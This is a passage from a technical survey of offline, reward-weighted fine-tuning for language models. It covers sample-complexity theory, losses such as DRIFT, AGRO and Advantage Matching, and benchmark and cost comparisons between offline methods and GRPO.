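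At a success rate of 1 in a million, the rule gives about one sample, which is in a sense correct. The target policy is right only 2% of the time, so the reference policy's own samples are already close to it. At β = 0.1, a success can multiply an answer's odds by at most 22,026, which isn't enough to make a one-in-a-million answer common. An online run that optimised the same objective exactly would also stop at 2%. The target is right half the time when the reference policy's success rate is about 1 in 22,000. A later section covers answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

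### The effect of β

β has no influence on how often the reference policy succeeds. It sets how heavily the target relies on the rare successes. On the 1% prompt the target is right 3% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1, and exp(KL) rises from 1 to 8 to 95. Halving β again, to 0.05, raises it only to 100, because a right answer's weight can't exceed one over the success rate. On the 1-in-10,000 prompt the same halving is expensive. The target goes from 69% to almost 100% and exp(KL) from about 300 to 10,000.

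Mu and colleagues derive a more pessimistic bound for DRIFT. They apply Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of exp(r/β), and find that the number of samples needed to estimate Z to a fixed precision can grow like exp(2R/β), where R is the largest return. For the 1% prompt at β = 0.1, their formula gives 1.8 million samples to estimate Z within 10% with 95% confidence, while a calculation using the actual variance gives about 38,000. They present the bound as a worst case, and it is more useful as a warning against very small β than as a guide to how many samples to draw.

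Mu and colleagues also varied β in training. A value of 0.1 gave the best accuracy over five turns. Larger values put less extra weight on good exchanges and gave smaller gains, while smaller values, they report, concentrated the weights too much and made training less stable. But the differences were modest. The learning curves rose steadily over a broad range of β, and none collapsed.

The cap on the estimated weights probably explains part of this. With 16 samples and one success, the success gets a weight of 14.5 at β = 0.2 and 16.0 at β = 0.1, where 16 is the maximum. Lowering β further mostly changes how DRIFT weights successes relative to each other. Its return is 1 for a success on the first turn and 0.9 for one on the second. The first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second at β = 0.1 and 7.4 times at β = 0.05. So the ablation tests a preference for quick solutions at least as much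 as the sample requirement.

Varying the number of exchanges per prompt tests this more directly. When Mu and colleagues used fewer, more groups were all right or all wrong, and accuracy fell towards that of the same procedure with every weight set to 1. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the unweighted version averaged 54.9% over six benchmarks, against 60.5% for DRIFT with 16 exchanges per prompt. Weights can still differ within an all-wrong group because the return includes a penalty for repeated answers, although Mu and colleagues describe these weights as nearly uniform. At β = 0.1, a failed exchange with five different answers gets 55 times the weight of one that repeats the same answer five times. The model can therefore learn to vary its attempts even from prompts it never solved.

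### Long answers and many turns

Longer solutions are covered less well, mainly because the reference policy produces correct ones less often. Suppose a solution is a chain of steps and the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. It gets all the steps right about 1% of the time when there are 44, about once in 10,000 attempts when there are 87, and about once in a million when there are 131. Every additional 44 steps or so multiplies the number of samples needed for one success by 100.

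Weighted SFT avoids one problem with long text. Off-policy methods that compare two versions of a model usually multiply one probability ratio per token, so small shifts compound over hundreds of tokens until a few samples dominate the update. *Stable Asynchrony* calls this the curse of the horizon. The weight exp(r/β)/Z depends only on the reward, so a 5,000-token answer and a 50-token answer with the same reward get the same weight. This holds only while the samples come from πref.

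The advantage shrinks if reward accumulates over successive steps. In the example with 20 independent choices, the reward behind the target gives credit for each choice, and doubling the number of choices to 40 raises the sample size given by the KL rule from 1,600 to about 2.5 million. Similarly, if each of five turns in a conversation could earn a reward of 1, the ceiling on the density ratio at β = 0.1 would be e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. DRIFT stops at the first success, so a conversation earns at most 1. With the repetition penalty, returns range from −0.4 to 1, and the ceiling is e^14, or about 1.2 million.

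### Noisy rewards and the single-step theory

So far, every stored answer has had its true reward. If the reward comes from a human rating or a test that sometimes fails at random, the stored number is only an estimate, and exponentiating it makes the answer's weight too large on average. For example, with β = 0.1, an answer that passes a flaky test half the time has an average reward of 0.5, so its weight before division by Z should be exp(5) = 148. If the trainer scores each copy once, half the copies get a weight of exp(10) and half get 1, which averages to about 11,000, or 74 times too much. More samples don't help, because the average of exp(r/β) is not the same as exp(average r/β).

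Theorists have studied how much data is needed when rewards are noisy. They model the problem as a contextual bandit, where each prompt is a context and each complete answer is an action with a single reward. The learner knows the reference policy, πref, and gets n independent examples from it, each with a reward equal to a true value between 0 and 1 plus noise. It then returns a policy of its choice. The gap ε is the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective minus the value this policy achieves.

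Without a KL penalty, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best objective value grows like 1/ε², so halving the gap takes four times as much data. With a KL penalty of strength β, it can grow like 1/ε. This is because an error of δ in the estimated reward shifts an answer's log-odds by δ/β. The objective is curved near its maximum, so this shift lowers it by an amount proportional to δ²/β. With n samples, δ² falls like 1/n, and so does the gap.

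These analyses differ in the coverage they assume. Uniform coverage requires the data to represent every policy under consideration, including bad ones. For text this is close to impossible, since most possible answers are too rare to appear in any dataset. Single-policy coverage requires the data to represent only π*, and the ratio C from before measures how well they do so. Earlier work obtained 1/ε under uniform coverage, but only the slower 1/ε² under single-policy coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) was the first to obtain 1/ε under single-policy coverage.

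Their pessimistic algorithm estimates the reward of each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are thin, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the true reward. It then returns the policy πref exp(r̂/β)/Ẑ, where r̂ is the lowered reward. The learned policy's gap is bounded by an average squared reward error divided by β. This average is taken under a policy between the learned one and π*, and the data may not cover that intermediate policy. When every error is an underestimate, moving from π* to the learned policy shifts probability away from answers with large errors. The average squared error is then largest under π*, so coverage of π* is enough.

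Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For small ε, some problems with concentrability at most C require at least on the order of

C log 𝒩 × min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² }

samples, where log 𝒩 measures how many different reward functions the learner has to tell apart. This rules out any method that avoids the factor C on all problems. It doesn't make every problem with poor coverage hard, because a reward model that generalises well can learn about rare answers from common ones. Their upper bound uses a different measure of coverage that allows for this, so the two bounds don't quite match.

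Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed the gap for problems without such generalisation. With S prompts and A possible answers to each, the required number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

S A C / ( ε × max{ε, β} )

The slow rate applies while the gap ε is larger than β, and the fast rate applies once ε is smaller than β. At β = 0.1, halving the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 takes four times as much data, while halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 takes only twice as much. With a small β, the learner therefore benefits from the penalty only once the gap is small.

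The factor A is the new part of the lower bound, and it comes from two constructions. When the penalty is strong, the hard problems have many answers whose rewards are each slightly above or below one half. The learner has too few samples of each answer to tell which, and its small errors add up. When the penalty is weak, a third of the answers are equally good and the rest are slightly worse. π* spreads its probability over all the good ones, so C is only about 3, but the learner still has to tell good answers from worse ones among all A. Good coverage alone can't remove the dependence on A. The number of possible texts is so large that the formula is of no direct use for language models unless the rewards of different answers are related.

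The proofs also limit how far the lower bounds grow with C. At β = 0.1, the fast-rate bounds grow only until C reaches exp(2.5), or about 12, and the slow-rate bound that Ji and colleagues prove grows until C reaches about 148. The 1% prompt has C = 99.6, so only the slow-rate bound accounts for its full value of C. All these lower bounds also depend on noise in the rewards. With an exact check, checking an answer once gives its reward, and samples are then needed only to find good answers and weight them correctly.

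Pessimism isn't always necessary. Ji and colleagues cite a greedy method by Wu and colleagues that works without it but introduces a factor of exp(1/β), which is harmless at β = 1 (about 2.7) but prohibitive at β = 0.1 (about 22,000). Zhao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with the χ² divergence, or another divergence with enough curvature, achieves the 1/ε rate without pessimism or a coverage factor, because such penalties keep both the best policy and the learned one close to πref. However, the target policy is then no longer π*. In their simulations on small bandits and handwritten digits, coverage affected the gap under the KL penalty but had almost no effect under χ² once there was enough data. Zhao and colleagues also extend both results to pairwise comparisons, which a later section covers.

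*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) obtains the 1/ε rate when the penalty in the objective is KL(πref||π), with a coverage factor of C² for tabular problems. This guarantee doesn't apply to weighted SFT, which doesn't use that penalty.

These theorems analyse algorithms that estimate a reward function and derive the resulting policy from it exactly, whereas weighted SFT as practised fits a network to a finite set of weighted answers. The theorems therefore show how well a policy can be learned from noisy data, but they don't account for the fitting error or for the possibility that the samples for the 1% prompt may contain no success.

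### Several steps with random outcomes

A bandit has one step, but in a conversation or a task with tools, the model acts, receives a reply, and acts again. When the model's actions fully determine the replies, as in DRIFT, a whole exchange can still be treated as one long answer. This doesn't work when replies are random, because weighting exchanges by exp(return/β) would also favour those in which the replies happened to be helpful, which the model can't control.

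Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, extends the theory to this case. The setting has K combinations of situation and action, with unknown rewards and unknown random transitions. The horizon H is the effective number of steps, and also the largest total reward, since each step earns at most 1. For C of at least 4 and small ε, some problems require on the order of

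K C H³ / ( ε × max{ε, β} )

samples. This is the bandit formula with an extra factor H³. It holds for every estimator, so neither a better algorithm nor more computing can reduce the data needed on those problems. The hard cases contain pairs of actions that lead to states with slightly different chances of ending the reward stream. Only repeated visits reveal which is better, and a small difference matters more when the stream is long.

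Liu shows that a pessimistic algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when β is at least 1.4H. A penalty this strong keeps π* within a factor of about 2 of the reference policy in every situation. For smaller β, the guarantee has a factor of H⁴, or H³ once every relevant action has enough samples. With several turns, β = 0.1 is far below 1.4H.

Those bounds take coverage as given. If the data come from the reference policy, one would like to know how good the coverage is. With deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps, π* gives no exchange more than exp(H/β) times its reference probability. With random transitions no such ceiling exists in general. Liu proves a weaker relation. For any event with probability p under π*, its probability under the reference policy is at least

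exp(−2.75 H/β) × p^(1 + 6H/β)

At β = H, an event with probability 0.5 under π* is guaranteed a probability of at least about 1 in 2,000 exchanges under πref. For an event with probability 0.1, the guarantee falls to about 1 in 160 million. At H = 5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 301 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. But when β is at least 1.4H, the relation lets the pessimistic algorithm learn from reference data without a separate coverage assumption, and the number of samples stays polynomial in 1/ε. A lower bound of the same type shows that some polynomial increase is unavoidable for β of at least H, although it becomes large only at extremely high accuracy.

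The paper's most relevant result for precomputed samples may be a small example in which a learner without pessimism fails. The reference policy takes one common action half the time, and that action succeeds with probability 3/4. The policy spreads the other half of its probability over so many rare actions that each appears about once in the data, and each of these succeeds with probability 1/2. A sizeable share of the rare actions appear once and succeed, so a learner that relies on raw averages estimates that they always succeed. It moves at least half its probability to them and loses a constant fraction of the possible reward. This happens when β is below roughly H/log n, even though C is at most 6 when averaged over the target's choices. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this loss by discounting actions it has seen only once.

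Stored text is much like this example, since almost every long answer in a dataset appears only once. When the reward is noisy, weighted SFT can separate a good answer from a lucky one only through what the network generalises from similar answers. Averaging several scores for each answer, or lowering the scores of answers with few similar neighbours, would make it more like the pessimistic methods. This problem does not arise when the check is exact and the replies are deterministic, because luck then has no effect on the scores.

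It is less clear how much pessimism helps outside such constructed cases. In Liu's simulations at β = 8H, the learner without pessimism lost less than either pessimistic version, and it remains an open question whether pessimism is needed at all for large β. The proven bounds also have such large constants that, at the simulated sample sizes, they were worse than the loss from keeping the reference policy. The reference policy's success rate on each prompt is a better guide than any of these formulas for choosing N in a real run, and a small pilot sample can measure it for all but the hardest prompts.

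## Choosing the loss for stored samples

Filtering, weighting and regression can all use the same stored answers, but they differ in their target policy and in how they use wrong answers. The table gives each loss for a single prompt, where q is a recent copy of the model, F(y) is the share of reference answers that score no higher than y, and V* = β log Z.

| Method | Loss on a stored answer y | Source of the samples | Best policy |
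|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only successes | −log πθ(y) if r = 1, otherwise 0 | πref | πref restricted to right answers |
| Best-of-N distillation | −log πθ(y) for the best of N answers | πref | N F(y)^(N−1) πref(y), if no rewards tie |
| Raw reward | −r(y) log πθ(y) | πref | Proportional to πref(y) r(y) |
| Exponential weights | −[exp(r(y)/β)/Z] log πθ(y) | πref | π* |
| Importance-weighted SFT | −[q(y)/πref(y)] r(y) log πθ(y) | πref | Proportional to q(y) r(y) |
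| Squared regression | (β log[πθ(y)/πref(y)] − r(y) + V*)² | Any policy that can produce every answer | π* |

The last column assumes unlimited samples and a network that can represent the policy.

### Filtering and weighting

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the failures and runs ordinary SFT on the rest. With a pass/fail reward, its best policy is the limit of π* as β goes to zero. Best-of-N distillation keeps only the highest-reward answer of N for each prompt. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, not their size, so N replaces β in controlling how far the policy moves from the reference. If no rewards tie, its best policy has a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N from the reference policy, or about 1.2 for N = 8.

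Suppose a stored group has eight answers, two of them right. The next table scales the SFT weights to average 1.

| Method | Each right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, or raw pass/fail reward | 4 | 0 |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.2 | 3.92 | 0.026 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |
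| Regression target for πθ/πref, β = 0.1 | 4.00 | 0.0002 |

At β = 0.1, the six wrong answers together get about 0.01% of the weight, so exponential weighting is almost the same as filtering. This applies to DGO (the method in the ICLR Blogposts article) and DRIFT, since both use β = 0.1. VAR, by Du and colleagues, belongs to the same family.

Filtering and exponential weighting still differ when a group has no successes. Filtering drops the group, while exponential weighting trains on all its failures equally. In Mu and colleagues' data, 11.5% of groups were all wrong with four exchanges per prompt, 5.8% with 16 and 2.0% with 128. Filtering also gives a prompt with seven successes seven times the total weight of a prompt with one, unless the trainer corrects for this. Dividing the weights by each prompt's own Z makes the totals equal.

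Raw and exponential weights differ much more when wrong answers can earn partial credit. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that gives one third for correct formatting and two thirds for a correct result. If all eight answers follow the format but six are wrong, raw weighting gives the wrong answers half of the total weight, while exponential weighting at β = 0.1 gives them 0.4%. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the raw weights but not π*.

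*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on the best of N answers with an exponentially weighted loss, renewing the samples during training. GPT-4-Turbo judged each method's answers against reference answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N won 98.1% of the time and the weighted loss 98.3%, but the best-of-N summaries averaged 409 characters and the weighted-loss summaries 250. On a helpfulness benchmark, best-of-N won 88.3% of the time and the weighted loss 92.7%.

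Their loss also shows what happens to the weight when the samples come from a policy πt other than the reference. It penalises divergence from πref with strength α and from πt with strength β, and the weight becomes

(πref(y)/πt(y))^(α/(α+β)) × exp(A(y)/(α+β))

where A is the reward minus the group average. As β approaches zero, this becomes the full importance-sampling correction. With α = β the exponent is one half, so an answer that πt produces 100 times as often as πref loses only a factor of 10. The second penalty makes the weights less extreme but moves the target towards πt. He and colleagues also cap the product of the two factors to prevent very large gradients.

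Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), a method by Qin and Springenberg, starts from expected reward without a KL penalty. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + log u. Setting u = πθ/q gives, for rewards that are never negative,

E[r] under πθ ≥ E[ (q/πref) r (1 + log(πθ/q)) ] under πref

With q = πref, maximising the right-hand side is SFT weighted by raw reward, which for pass/fail rewards means training only on the samples that pass. The bound is tighter if q is close to the current model, and exact if the two are equal. But iw-SFT then gives more weight to the successes that the model already makes more likely than πref does. If there are two right answers, and the model has tripled the probability of one relative to πref and left the other unchanged, their weights are 3 and 1. Nothing in this loss restores the reference policy's balance between them.

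### Training only on the last turn

DRIFT's derivation applies an exchange's weight to every answer in it, but Mu and colleagues train only on the last answer, to avoid rewarding the failed attempts before it. This choice changes the best policy. An exchange stops at the first right answer or after the fifth turn, so the model trains only on right answers at turns one to four. The best policy at those turns is the reference policy restricted to right answers, whatever the value of β. β still affects how much each exchange counts, and at the fifth turn it sets the balance between right and wrong answers.

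The original objective allows more early mistakes than the last-turn loss does. Suppose the reference policy has a 25% chance of success at every turn and never repeats an answer. With DRIFT's settings, an exchange that succeeds on the second turn has 37% of the weight of one that succeeds on the first. The target policy for whole exchanges would therefore get the first answer right about 72% of the time. Under the last-turn loss, the target is 100%, which is probably closer to what a user wants.

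Mu and colleagues compared the two versions on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the same exchanges and weights. Training on the last turn alone reached higher accuracy, with a smoother learning curve. They attribute this to lower variance, which comes with some added bias. Their proof of lower variance assumes a condition on how the omitted gradients vary with the retained ones, and their bound on the bias grows with the largest weight and the number of turns. The experiment supports training on the last turn alone for conversations that stop at the first success. If earlier turns contain useful steps, as in a task with tools, the model would no longer be trained on those steps.

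### Regression on the log-ratio

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

β log( π*(y)/πref(y) ) = r(y) − V*

The squared loss trains the network to satisfy this equation on the stored answers. In the group of eight, the estimate of V* is 0.861, so the target is 0.139 for a right answer and −0.861 for a wrong one. These targets correspond to four times the answer's reference probability and about 1/5,500 of it, respectively. The ratios equal the exponential weights in weighted SFT, where a weight of 0.0002 means that a wrong answer has almost no effect on training. In regression, the same ratio sets a target for the wrong answer's probability, so the loss directly pushes that probability down.

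The methods in this family differ mainly in how they obtain V*:

- DRO trains a second network to predict it from the prompt, and can therefore learn from one answer per prompt.
- A*PO estimates it from a group of reference answers, as β log of the average of exp(r/β). It keeps πref fixed and trains on fresh answers from the current model.
- OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, uses the same estimate but trains on answers from a lagged copy of the model, which also replaces πref in the loss. It clears the stored answers whenever it updates that copy, so that every estimate uses samples from a single policy.
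- AGRO, which Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, introduced, removes V* from the loss. At the optimum, r − β log(πθ/πref) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so AGRO minimises its variance across answers.
- QRPO, by Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's rewards. If rewards don't tie, the quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1), or about 2,200 at β = 0.1. Pass/fail rewards tie constantly, so this formula doesn't hold for them.

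With the exact V*, the squared loss has the same best policy, π*, for any sampling distribution that gives every possible answer some probability. The loss is a weighted sum of squares that are all zero at π*, and changing the sampler changes only the weights. Weighted SFT lacks this property because its best policy is proportional to the sampling distribution times the SFT weight.

Simply running a policy gradient on stored samples doesn't work either. In a small simulation by Tang and colleagues, the usual gradient with a KL penalty fails to reach π* when the samples come from πref, while AGRO reaches it. If the reference policy solves a prompt 25% of the time and β = 1, π* solves it 48% of the time. The usual gradient stops at 42% because it averages the reward term over the reference policy's answers and the penalty over the current policy's. When the samples come from the current policy,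 AGRO's off-policy update is proportional to the ordinary KL-regularised gradient.

### Where the guarantee fails

The choice of sampler matters again if the network can't represent π*. In the earlier three-answer example, the target was (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and the network could represent only two policies, the uniform U and the lopsided S. S scored higher on the objective. With samples from the reference policy, the average squared error in log-probability is 2.7 for U and 2.1 for S, so regression selects S. With samples from π*, the errors are 0.3 for U and 2.75 for S, so regression selects U, as weighted SFT did. Regression on reference samples selects the better policy in this example, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in others.

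Finite data are a more serious problem, because eight long answers cover almost none of the reference policy's probability. A flexible enough network can match all eight targets exactly and still assign arbitrary probabilities to the remaining answers. With weighted SFT, the problem is that the exact optimum on the stored set puts all the probability on those eight answers. In practice, both methods rely on early stopping and on the network generalising sensibly from the stored answers to similar ones.

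Estimating V* adds error. For the earlier prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, one success among eight samples gives an estimate of 0.79, while the true value is 0.54. The right answer's target ratio is then 8 instead of about 100, and the target ratio for each wrong answer is about 12 times too low. If all eight samples fail, the estimate is zero and every target ratio is 1. The first update then does nothing, and later ones pull those answers back towards their reference probabilities. This effect is milder than that of weighted SFT, which would train on the eight failures as demonstrations.

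AGRO avoids this error because its loss depends only on differences between the answers' log-ratios. At β = 0.1, it requires each right answer's log-ratio to be 10 higher than each wrong one's. But with only a few stored answers, the model can satisfy this while making all of them less likely, if the wrong ones fall further. OAPL's V* estimate prevents this at the optimum by giving right answers a target above their starting probability.

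### Why negative examples help, and why they destabilise training

A right and a wrong solution may share their first 200 tokens and differ in one step. Weighted SFT raises the probability of the right solution, including the shared tokens. A loss that also lowers the probability of the wrong solution can concentrate the update on the step where they differ. In the group of eight, the GRPO advantages sum to zero, so their effects on an opening shared by all eight answers cancel. The initial OAPL errors don't sum to zero, and their net effect is to lower the probability of such an opening.

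Training on stored wrong answers is dangerous because, with a fixed negative advantage, the loss term −A log πθ can fall without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. Online training limits this because the model stops sampling an answer once it has become rare, but a stored answer comes back in every epoch, however unlikely it has become. The softmax also redistributes the lost probability to the other options in proportion to their current probabilities, and those options may be wrong too.

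PPO-style clipping stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen far enough, but Ritter and colleagues point out that it can't pull the model back after a step that was too large. The squared loss can, because its gradient reverses once an answer's log-ratio falls below its target. This protection weakens as β shrinks. In the group of eight, a wrong answer's target log-ratio is −8.6 at β = 0.1 and about −999 at β = 0.001, which is too low to act as a practical limit.

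*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* deals with the problem by using a version of GRPO, designed for very stale samples, that excludes wrong answers it identifies as harmful. The analysis traces the harm to the later part of an answer, but the method excludes the whole answer to be safe.

In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested signed advantages on a fixed dataset. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models on human-written Python programs, in groups of four with at least one correct and one incorrect program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt at three levels of APPS+, a programming benchmark. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward.

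| Training | 0.5B model, interview level | 7B model, introductory | 7B model, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 4.5 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 1.87 | 9.21 | 1.38 |
| RLOO advantages | 0.12 | 6.98 | 2.06 |
| GRPO advantages | 0.59 | 7.72 | 2.67 |
| exp(GRPO advantage) | 2.15 | 7.14 | 2.38 |

Signed advantages did little for the small model, which solved almost nothing before training, perhaps because such a model mainly needs examples to imitate. For the larger model, SFT was best on easy problems, while the GRPO advantages nearly doubled the score on the hardest ones. The exponential version also did well on hard problems while keeping every weight positive, so negative weights explain only part of that gain. It also spreads weight much more evenly across samples than DRIFT does. With a pass/fail reward and one success in four samples, exp(advantage) would leave 23% of the weight on the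 wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues did not tune learning rates or rewards systematically. The ranking also changed on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, where the GRPO advantages raised the small model's score from 36.2% to 39.4% and the exponential weights lowered it to 35%. People wrote the programs, so neither loss has π* as its target. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how negative examples affect models than about the theory of reference samples.

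*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares six offline losses on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. SFT, two variants of SFT, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and offline GRPO scored close together on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO, which trains on the contrast between a better and a worse answer, scored clearly higher on both models.

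DPO evidently improved the answers that the models generated, but it also made the dataset's answers extremely unlikely. The DPO-trained models had a cross-entropy of 8.6 and 9.0 on the GSM8K answers. If these are averages per token, the typical token had a probability of less than 1 in 5,000. Like AGRO, DPO depends only on differences between log-ratios, so its loss alone does not prevent such low probabilities. DPO also changed the last third of the network far more than the other losses did.

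### Advantage Matching

The *Advantage Matching* paper puts several of these losses into one framework. It defines the soft advantage of a policy as an answer's reward minus the policy's average KL-regularised reward on that prompt. Do and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal exactly when β log(πθ/πref) equals the policy's soft advantage for every answer. Their loss is the squared difference between the two. The soft advantage changes as the model improves, so the method doesn't require estimating V* in advance.

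For whole answers sampled from the current model, this difference is the one AGRO squares, up to sign. Advantage Matching holds the soft advantage fixed when computing the gradient. Do and colleagues show that this gradient equals the ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient. The new framework therefore agrees with AGRO in this case, and it also extends the idea to individual steps and other sources of data.

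For samples from an older policy πs, Do and colleagues multiply the squared error by the importance weight πθ/πs and test several baselines, the amounts they subtract from the reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, subtracting the average reward gave a mean score of 43.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for subtracting nothing and 41.5% for subtracting the older policy's average KL-regularised reward. Do and colleagues describe the target that uses this last baseline as biased. But each baseline is the same for every answer to a prompt, so with exact importance weights it doesn't change the expected gradient. The gap in scores is more likely due to differences in variance, or to chance variation between runs. Without the importance weights, the baseline does change the expected gradient, as Tang and colleagues warn.

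These runs used β = 0.001. If an answer's log-ratio changes by 10, the KL term in the error changes by only 0.01, while the advantages are often several tenths. With a KL term this small, the method is close to an importance-weighted policy gradient, so its good results are weak evidence of how accurately regression would fit π* at β = 0.1.

A related squared loss, TBRM, treats the network's raw outputs as estimates of future reward. Do and colleagues could train it stably only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training collapsed on their other base models, although they tried various settings. So a squared loss doesn't guarantee stable training, even though its optimum is finite.

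The offline form of Advantage Matching makes a stronger assumption than the other methods here. It treats the stored solutions as samples from π* and sets π*(y) to about 1 for each, which can't be true of two different solutions to the same problem. The simplified loss is πθ(y) (log πθ(y))², with the first factor held fixed when computing the gradient. This loss gives almost no weight to solutions with very low probability under the model, so it mainly reinforces solutions close to what the model already generates.

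Do and colleagues added this loss to online training, using mostly human-written solutions for mathematics. The average score rose from 43.2% to 45.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but fell from 40.6% to 40.0% on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They suggest the difference arose because the mathematics model's own reasoning was closer to the stored solutions. When they gave the offline loss a large coefficient, training favoured imitating those solutions over increasing the online reward.

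## What is saved, and where offline training has matched online training

All the losses in the previous section can run on stored answers, which avoids much of the computation the online loop requires. On some mathematics benchmarks, models trained this way have been as accurate as models trained online. In other comparisons, including one that was carefully controlled, online training did much better.

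### The costs of the online loop

*RoiRL* (2025) replaces online training with rounds of weighted SFT because online training keeps a reference model in memory, repeatedly samples long answers, and computes their probabilities under both the current and the reference model. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks: the time spent copying weights between machines, the waiting at the end of each batch, and having to rerun the whole loop after any change to the learning rate or loss.

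| Cost in the online loop | With precomputed answers |
|---|---|
| Generating answers at every step | One pass before training |
| Scoring answers | Once per stored answer |
| Copying new weights to the generation engine | None |
| Waiting for the longest answer in each batch | Only at the end of the single pass |
| Reference model in memory | Not needed for weighted SFT |
| Learned reward model in memory | Only while scoring |
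| Computing gradients on the answers | Remains, often for several epochs |
| Rerunning to tune the settings | Training only |
| Renewing the samples | Another full pass each time |

If answers average 500 tokens and the longest in a batch has 2,000, the average slot spends three quarters of the generation phase waiting for the longest answer to finish. With a fixed list of prompts, the engine can fill each slot with the next prompt as soon as an answer ends. Asynchronous online systems also reduce the waiting, but they introduce policy lag.

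How much memory precomputing saves depends on what the online run has to hold in memory. PPO needs a critic, and a learned reward needs a reward model. GRPO with a programmatic reward and no KL penalty needs no critic, reward model or reference model, so precomputing frees little beyond the memory used for generation.

Precomputing samples doesn't necessarily reduce the number of answers generated or the amount of training. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gave GRPO and an offline method equal budgets of 19,200 sampled answers to 100 easy prompts. GRPO sampled from the current model as it trained, while the offline method sampled only from the untrained model. GRPO trained on 12.4 million tokens in 300 updates. The offline method made several passes over its correct answers, totalling 47.2 million tokens in 6,920 updates. The saving comes from faster generation and reusing samples,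 but long training on short answers can offset some of it.

The saving tends to grow with model size. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. For the smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO cost $7.81 per training step and offline DPO cost $5.95 including dataset creation, a saving of 24%. For the largest, at 14 billion, GRPO cost $36.99 and DPO cost $7.09, a saving of 81%.

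### Matches on checked mathematics problems

The ICLR Blogposts article tests DGO on Qwen3-8B with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. DGO and GRPO both used eight answers per problem, and every method took the same number of gradient steps. DGO used β = 0.1. In the table, Refit trains on the reference policy's answers with the raw reward as the weight, while SFT and VAR train on demonstrations.

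| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Hours | Peak memory (GB) | MATH accuracy | Hours | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.72% | – | – | 55.80% | – | – |
| SFT | 88.40% | 2.85 | 57.59 | 57.26% | 5.93 | 70.68 |
| VAR | 88.64% | 6.46 | 58.39 | 60.17% | 12.82 | 71.24 |
| Refit | 89.23% | 6.96 | 57.24 | 58.36% | 14.31 | 69.37 |
| GRPO | 90.01% | 45.35 | 82.95 | 61.37% | 55.68 | 83.96 |
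| DGO | 90.67% | 6.79 | 57.23 | 61.96% | 13.79 | 68.96 |

GRPO took 6.7 times as long as DGO on GSM8K and 4.0 times as long on MATH. DGO's peak memory was 31% lower on GSM8K and 18% lower on MATH.

It is unclear whether DGO's hours include generating the answers. VAR generated none, yet it took almost as long as DGO, which suggests that DGO's hours leave out most of the generation or that generation was very quick. DGO needed about 60,000 answers of at most 1,024 tokens for GSM8K and 96,000 of at most 2,048 for MATH. At 5,000 tokens per second, a plausible speed for an 8-billion-parameter model on one modern GPU, generating them would take at most 3.4 hours for GSM8K and 10.9 hours for MATH. Even with those hours added to DGO's total, GRPO would take more than four times as long on GSM8K and more than twice as long on MATH. A faster generation engine for the online run would also narrow the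 gap.

Part of the memory saving may come from the implementation, because the GRPO runs loaded a reference model. With LoRA, the reference model is the original weights with the added matrices switched off, so a trainer can avoid keeping a second copy.

The accuracy results suggest that DGO matches online training, but they don't show that it does better. The article gives no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so DGO's lead of 0.66 points is about nine answers, which is within the range of chance. The MATH dataset contains 12,500 problems and the runs trained on 12,000 of them, so a separate test set could have had at most 500, and DGO's lead there would be about three answers. The tight limits on answer length could also reward a model for learning to finish in time, and the results don't show how the methods would compare for models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens.

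DGO beats Refit by a larger margin, 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on MATH. Both methods put nearly all the weight on right answers when there are any. But Refit uses raw rewards, which, like filtering, give more weight to problems the model solves often, while DGO weights every problem equally. If the gap is real, this difference probably explains most of it.

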